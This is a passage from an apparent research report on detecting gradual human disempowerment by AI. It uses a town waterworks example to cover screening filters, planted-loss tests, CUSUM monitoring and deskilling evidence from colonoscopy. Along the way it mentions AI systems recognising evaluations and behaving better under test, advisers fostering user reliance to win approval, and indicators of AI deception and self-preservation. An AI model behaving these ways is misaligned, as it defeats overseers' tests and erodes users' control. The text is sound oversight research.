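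Applied to the waterworks, this principle favours a budget that counts only the losses the AI causes. Doing nothing new would then use none of the budget, provided the AI's earlier actions had left no delayed losses. McMahan and Zhu prove that when an action that uses none of the budget is always available, checking one action at a time cannot lead to a dead end. A floor has no comparable guarantee, but a budget doesn't guarantee any particular level of power. Outside events could leave the staff with 3 bits while the AI's budget was still full. The town therefore needs both rules, so that the screen refuses further losses when the budget runs out and somebody restores the staff's power if it falls below the floor.

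### Power that people choose to give up

People can also cause a breach deliberately. Suppose the council wants to hand water treatment to the AI permanently because the AI makes fewer mistakes, and the staff would lose 0.5 bit as a result. At 8.2 bits, the handover would breach the floor, so the screen would overrule the council's choice in order to protect people's range of choices.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in conversations with AI assistants, defines disempowerment by outcomes instead of capacities, so losing a skill does not count in itself. By that standard, the council is not disempowered as long as the results fit its values. The definition makes sense for a single conversation, but a town also needs to know who can treat the water if the AI fails.

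Staff would lose little power by handing treatment to the AI if they could take it over again within a month. The screen should count only what they couldn't take back in time, and regularly check what they can still take back, because staff who never practise will eventually be unable to take over.

Consent is also weaker evidence when the AI has influenced it. In Oberman's model, the share of behaviour that follows an adviser's suggestions, $\varepsilon_t$, changes according to

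$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

The advice makes people rely on it for a fraction $\eta$ of the behaviour they still decide for themselves, while a fraction $\delta$ of existing reliance fades. With $\eta=10\%$ and $\delta=2\%$ a month, reliance rises from zero to 10% after one month and 65% after a year, so a check in the first month would greatly underestimate later reliance. Oberman proves that an adviser rewarded for approval can gain by encouraging reliance if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the best strategy encourages reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. A cap imposed from outside limits how much control people can lose, though it doesn't recover value the adviser has already steered away.

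The town should therefore seek independent advice and give itself time to reconsider before giving up power permanently. Heitzig and Potham's AI would sometimes ask people to confirm a command, particularly an irreversible one. If people make mistakes 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, it asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

### Choosing what happens next

After a breach, the AI could take the action that loses people the least power. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a safety filter with a monitor that judges each proposed action and a fallback policy that takes over when the monitor rejects one. This is fast enough to handle a burst main. But the action that preserves the most power may be one that nobody would accept, such as preventing operators from resigning, so the AI should choose only from fallback actions that people have approved beforehand. TurnTrout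 assumes that an AI does nothing if it has no plan within its limit. That would be a poor fallback after the retirements, because nobody would start training replacements.

Handing the decision to people suits problems such as retraining, where the council has to approve the money anyway. It is too slow for emergencies, and it works only while the staff still understand the plant well enough to decide. During an 18-month breach, they would also have to decide every routine pump setting, and they might start approving requests without reading them. They could instead approve whole classes of harmless actions until human power recovers.

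Heitzig and Potham replace the constraint with soft maximisation, which always gives an answer by choosing partly at random while favouring actions with higher long-term scores. For example, if three actions lead to scores of 7.9, 7.6 and 7.0 bits and $\beta_r$, the strength of that preference, is 1, the AI picks them with probabilities of about 43%, 35% and 23%. At $\beta_r=10$, the probabilities are 89%, 11% and 0.2%. The AI often picks a harmful action when $\beta_r$ is low, but raising it makes the AI rely more heavily on a measure that may be wrong. Soft maximisation also doesn't guarantee a floor, and in its pure form it ignores the AI's ordinary task.

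A penalty on lost power could allow the task's benefit to be weighed against that loss. But Donald Hobson, in a comment on TurnTrout's post, prefers a hard limit, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any penalty. TurnTrout replies that the analysis assumes a bounded benefit. For the waterworks, a bound would help only if the penalty for losing control of the plant exceeded the greatest possible benefit.

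The council could also lower the floor, which may be reasonable if the town has shrunk and has fewer districts to supply. But repeated reductions can recreate Case B. If the council lowered the floor by half a bit every five months, starting at month 20, the automations could continue until the staff had 4 bits at month 60. Each request to lower the floor should therefore state the total loss since the start, and the council should refuse any request meant to make room for losses the AI caused. A temporary reduction after the two retirements could expire after 18 months, when the new operators finish training. The floor should also rise when the town gains power. For example, a well that adds 1 bit should raise the floor to 9 bits.

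## Testing the screen and watching for slow loss in use

Before relying on the screen, the town can test it in a simulation where the tester knows exactly how each action will affect the staff's power. The tester hides harmful actions among harmless ones and counts how many of each the screen refuses. Once the real system is running, nobody knows exactly how much power the staff have, so the town has to estimate it repeatedly and decide when a drop in the estimates is more than noise.

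### Planting losses in a simulated town

A test could run as follows:

1. Build a simulated waterworks that calculates the staff's true power every month.
2. Write harmful actions with different delays and step sizes, from 6 bits at once to 0.1 bit a month.
3. Add harmless actions, including some that look suspicious, such as closing a valve for a month's maintenance.
4. Run the screen for 60 simulated months. Record what it refuses, how much power the staff lose and how much warning they get.
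5. Repeat the run with forecast errors, and then with the AI choosing the actions.

The table shows results for three versions of the waterworks screen, all with a tolerance of 0.15 bit. Forecasts are perfect except in the last row, which uses the accumulating random error of 0.03 bit a month from earlier sections.

| Planted action | 12-month horizon | 24-month horizon | 24-month horizon and 8-bit floor |
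|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits at once, after 6 months | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 6 bits at once, after 24 months | Passes, 12 months' warning | Refused | Refused |
| 6 bits at once, after 36 months | Passes, 12 months' warning | Passes, 24 months' warning | Passes, 24 months' warning |
| 0.3 bit a month, no delay | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 0.1 bit a month, no delay | 6 bits lost | 6 bits lost | 2 bits lost |
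| 0.1 bit a month, each step delayed 24 months | 2.6 bits lost | 0.3 bit lost | 0.3 bit lost |
| Harmless actions refused | About 11% | About 25% | About 25% |

The screen handles small steps better when their effects are delayed. The forecast for each new step includes the losses from earlier steps that haven't arrived yet, so they add up in a way that immediate losses don't. With a 12-month horizon, 13 steps pass the screen before the pending losses exceed the tolerance. The screen then refuses everything. If the AI does nothing while the losses arrive, the baseline falls with them, and another 13 steps pass.

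The simulation must not share the screen's forecasting model. For example, some simulated operators should retire earlier than the screen assumes. If the two shared a model, every forecast would be right by construction and the test would only check the screen's arithmetic. Someone other than the screen's designer should write the harmful actions, because a designer will tend to include the losses the screen was built to catch.

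Some planted actions should score well on the task, because the AI is most likely to pick those if the screen misses them. The tester should report both how many harmful actions pass the screen and how often the AI takes one. Small tests prove little about rare failures. If the screen catches all 50 planted losses of one kind, its true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require catching all of about 300.

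An AI that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in service. Meta's safety policy lists the ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, among those that could contribute to a loss of control, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. It doesn't affect runs where the tester submits actions directly to the screen, but it could make results look too good in runs where the AI chooses the actions.

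Several experiments described earlier resemble parts of this test. Farquhar and colleagues planted a known cheat but had no screen. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested a filter with known forecast errors, but only against immediate harm. Mitelut and colleagues simulated a slow loss of human agency without a filter. None of these experiments measured how often a screen for loss of human power misses losses of different delays and step sizes, or how many harmless actions it refuses.

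### Telling a slow loss from noise

Suppose that, once the screen is in use, the town estimates the staff's power every month with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 0.2 bit. It could do this by switching off the AI and asking the staff to bring about 52 outcomes, picked at random from the original 1,024. If they manage half, the estimate is 9 bits, with a standard error of about 0.2. The method gets worse as power falls. With 4 bits left, the staff would on average manage fewer than one of the 52.

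Comparing two estimates combines their errors, so the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.28 bit. A common rule is to treat a difference as real when it exceeds two standard errors, or 0.57 bit here. In Case B, where the staff lose 0.1 bit a month, each comparison of one month with the month before would have only a 5% chance of raising an alarm, compared with about 2% if nothing were wrong.

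Comparing with a fixed starting estimate works much better, because the total loss grows while the error stays the same. After $n$ months the expected difference is $0.1n$ bits, which passes 0.57 in month 6. The chance of an alarm is about 55% that month and rises to 99% by month 12.

An error in the starting estimate affects every later comparison. If that estimate were 0.3 bit too low, the expected difference wouldn't pass the limit until month 9. The town should therefore take many readings before the AI arrives and average them. It should also vary which staff and procedures it tests, since people who repeat the same drill every month get better at the drill while their other skills fade.

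### Adding up the shortfalls

Comparing only the latest estimate with the start wastes the readings in between. The statistician E. S. Page published a method in 1954 that uses all of them, now called the cumulative-sum or CUSUM chart. For the waterworks, let $P_0$ be the starting level of power and $M_n$ the estimate in month $n$. The chart tracks

$$G_n=\max\big(0,\ G_{n-1}+(P_0-M_n)-r\big),\qquad G_0=0,$$

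and raises an alarm when $G_n$ exceeds a threshold $u$. Each month adds the shortfall below the starting level, minus an allowance $r$. While power is steady, random errors mostly cancel and the allowance keeps pulling the total back toward zero. A lasting shortfall larger than $r$ makes the total climb.

With $r=0.1$ bit, if the errors cancel out, the first five months of Case B add 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 bit to the total, which reaches 1 bit in month 5. A threshold of 0.95 bit would then give an alarm one month before the fixed comparison is expected to, with far fewer false alarms.

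The University of the Aegean's lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) recommend an allowance of half the shift that the chart should detect. When a shift of that size is sudden and lasting, a chart with this allowance detects it fastest on average among all charts with the same rate of false alarms. An allowance of 0.1 bit is therefore best for detecting a loss of 0.2 bit.

The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and delay. Statisticians describe both with the average run length, which the software company SAS defines as the expected number of readings before the chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change. SigmaXL, another software company, calculates that with an allowance of half a standard error and a threshold of 4.77 standard errors (0.95 bit here), false alarms come every 370 readings on average. The median is only 255,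 so a town could easily get one much sooner than the average suggests. Those figures apply to a chart that watches for both rises and falls. A chart that watches only for losses has about half as many false alarms, as in the following approximate figures for monthly readings:

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a lasting loss of 0.2 bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 bit | 3 years | 4 months |
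| 0.6 bit | 10 years | 6 months |
| 0.8 bit | 28 years | 8 months |
| 0.95 bit | 62 years | 10 months |

If a false alarm takes the town a week to check, a threshold of 0.6 bit seems reasonable. But a town that kept separate charts for 20 abilities at that threshold would get a false alarm about every six months. These figures assume that the town knows the starting level exactly. If its estimate were 0.05 bit too high, the average time to a false alarm at the highest threshold would fall from 62 years to about 10.

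In Case A, no chart of the staff's power would give a useful warning, because it would stay flat until the operators had gone. The town therefore also has to track the conditions for a safe end state, such as having replacements in training. In Case B, about half a bit of power has been lost by the time the alarm goes off, so the floor should be at least that far above the level the town must not fall below.

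### Skills after AI arrives: the endoscopists

Some of the most direct evidence about people's skills after they start using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether it was switched on.

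In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the whole drop. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas whatever equipment they use. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is below the rate before the centres introduced it, though chance could explain that difference. Rates also fell most at the two centres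 where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by luck.

In the same data, whether the AI appears to improve detection depends on the baseline. Detection with the AI is 3 points higher than in the AI-off examinations from the same months, but 3 points lower than in the months before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because doctors in the comparison group may already have come to rely on it.

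In one of the letters in response, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that if a tool reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and shift their effort to exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They thought this would become unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In a reply published with the letter, the original researchers described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

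A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. The researchers followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

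| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate afterwards was no different from their starting rate once the researchers allowed for changes in the patients. This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group also had more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden a loss.

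Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. This difference in study design could reconcile the two results, and any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. For the waterworks, that would mean a short recovery time, which would help with planning, but staff could still lack the skills they need if the AI failed during a burst main.

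Okumura and colleagues used cumulative-sum charts to follow doctors at one centre for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline in more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, while the weaker ones stayed about the same. The team included developers of the AI system. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that the doctors used AI in some examinations throughout, which makes it hard to separate the AI's direct help from what the doctors learned.

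These results show possible lost skill in Poland and no clear loss elsewhere. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. None of the studies shows a loss of power beyond this possible loss of skill, because the hospitals could still switch off the AI, and in Norway they did. Relying on the AI may be sensible delegation while it works, but doctors who can no longer spot growths themselves can't spot the ones it misses. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that some people won't care who finds a cancer as long as more are found, but that a biased AI without supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

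People who learn the job with AI from the beginning raise a separate concern, which resembles Case A. A town could have plenty of newly trained operators, none of whom had ever run the plant alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped trainees and less experienced doctors find more adenomas. It identifies how they perform unaided after such training as the priority for future research.

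### Judgement handed over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* looked for people handing over their judgement as well as their tasks. Its researchers, some of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation had what they called disempowerment potential if it could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace their own value judgements, or lead to actions at odds with their values.

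Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The researchers point out that even small percentages can affect many people. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations.

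They also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages written by the AI and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

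The rates depend on how well a language model judges such conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

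The study mostly shows people choosing to delegate in ways that might reduce their control over their own decisions. The cases of regret are closer to lost power, although these people could presumably still write their own messages next time. The study doesn't measure lost skill. A test for slow loss also needs to track whether the same person grows more dependent from month to month, which the researchers couldn't do because privacy rules limited them to single conversations.

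Separate data from users' feedback cover a longer period, from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common over that time, especially after May 2025. This could reflect changes in the AI, in users' trust or in who left feedback, and the researchers don't claim to know which. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of loss, and may even be higher where the risk is greater.

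### Measuring influence across a society

No one can switch off AI across a whole society to measure what people can still do without it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes that researchers measure disempowerment, and it gives two figures that could serve as starting points. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and pay for human labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. The paper treats these shares as signs of how strongly human wants and human work still drive the economy.

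Shares matter because growth can hide a loss of influence. If the economy tripled while labour's share fell from 60% to 30%, total pay would rise by half. People would be richer, but employers would depend on them much less. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this relative disempowerment, as opposed to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs.

Neither labour's share of income nor consumer spending's share of GDP measures human influence directly. Labour's share could fall because a few human owners took more of the income, which would concentrate power in those people. Consumer spending could stay at 70% if governments gave everyone an income, even if people no longer had a say in its size. If AI systems recommended most purchases, we couldn't tell from the spending figures whose preferences they reflected.

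Investment in training might give an earlier warning. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace, before it can do the work. A fall in apprenticeships could therefore come years before a fall in wages, much as the lapse in Case A comes two years before the loss of power. But apprenticeships could also fall because people are sensibly preparing for other jobs.

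*Who's in Charge?* suggests a different comparison, between the work of teams that combine people and AI and the work of human-only teams. Mixed teams may outcompete human-only teams before fully autonomous AI does. If the mixed teams' work consistently expresses different values, competition would spread those values whether or not anyone preferred them. Researchers could make the comparison while human-only teams still exist, since there may be none left later.

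Other proposed indicators track the AI instead of the people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes seven by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, including deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources. These would help detect an AI that was trying to take control, but they could all stay at zero while companies and governments replaced people with perfectly obedient systems.

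Beneficial delegation and displacement can produce the same statistics, because in both, AI makes a growing share of decisions and people practise less. *Who's in Charge?* gives the harmless example of navigators who lose the ability to steer by the stars but gain satellite navigation. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that delegation isn't disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement.

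*Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a way to examine those conditions. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not already certain to be met, and to achieve them reliably. People therefore need to be able to change their goals, observe what is happening, decide and intervene, handle disruptions, and keep the parts of the system working toward the same ends. An assessment of control also has to specify whose control and at what level. A council that lets an AI set the pumps loses control of pump settings, but it can keep control of the water supply if it can change the AI's targets, check water quality with its own instruments and hire someone else to run the plant. The residents may have no control at either level, even if the council controls the supply.

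A town can use drills to check whether these powers are real. Each year, staff could take back a few randomly chosen automated procedures and record how long it takes and what goes wrong. A whole society would have to rely on partial substitutes, such as observing what happens during a major AI outage or whether a law that AI companies oppose still passes and takes effect.

Competition makes even those results hard to interpret. A company may have the legal right, the staff and the equipment to stop using AI, yet expect to go bankrupt within a year if it did. By most indicators, it would still be delegating by choice. To find out whether it could take the work back in practice, researchers would need to know what would happen if its competitors also stopped using AI, which they can't learn from any single company's records.
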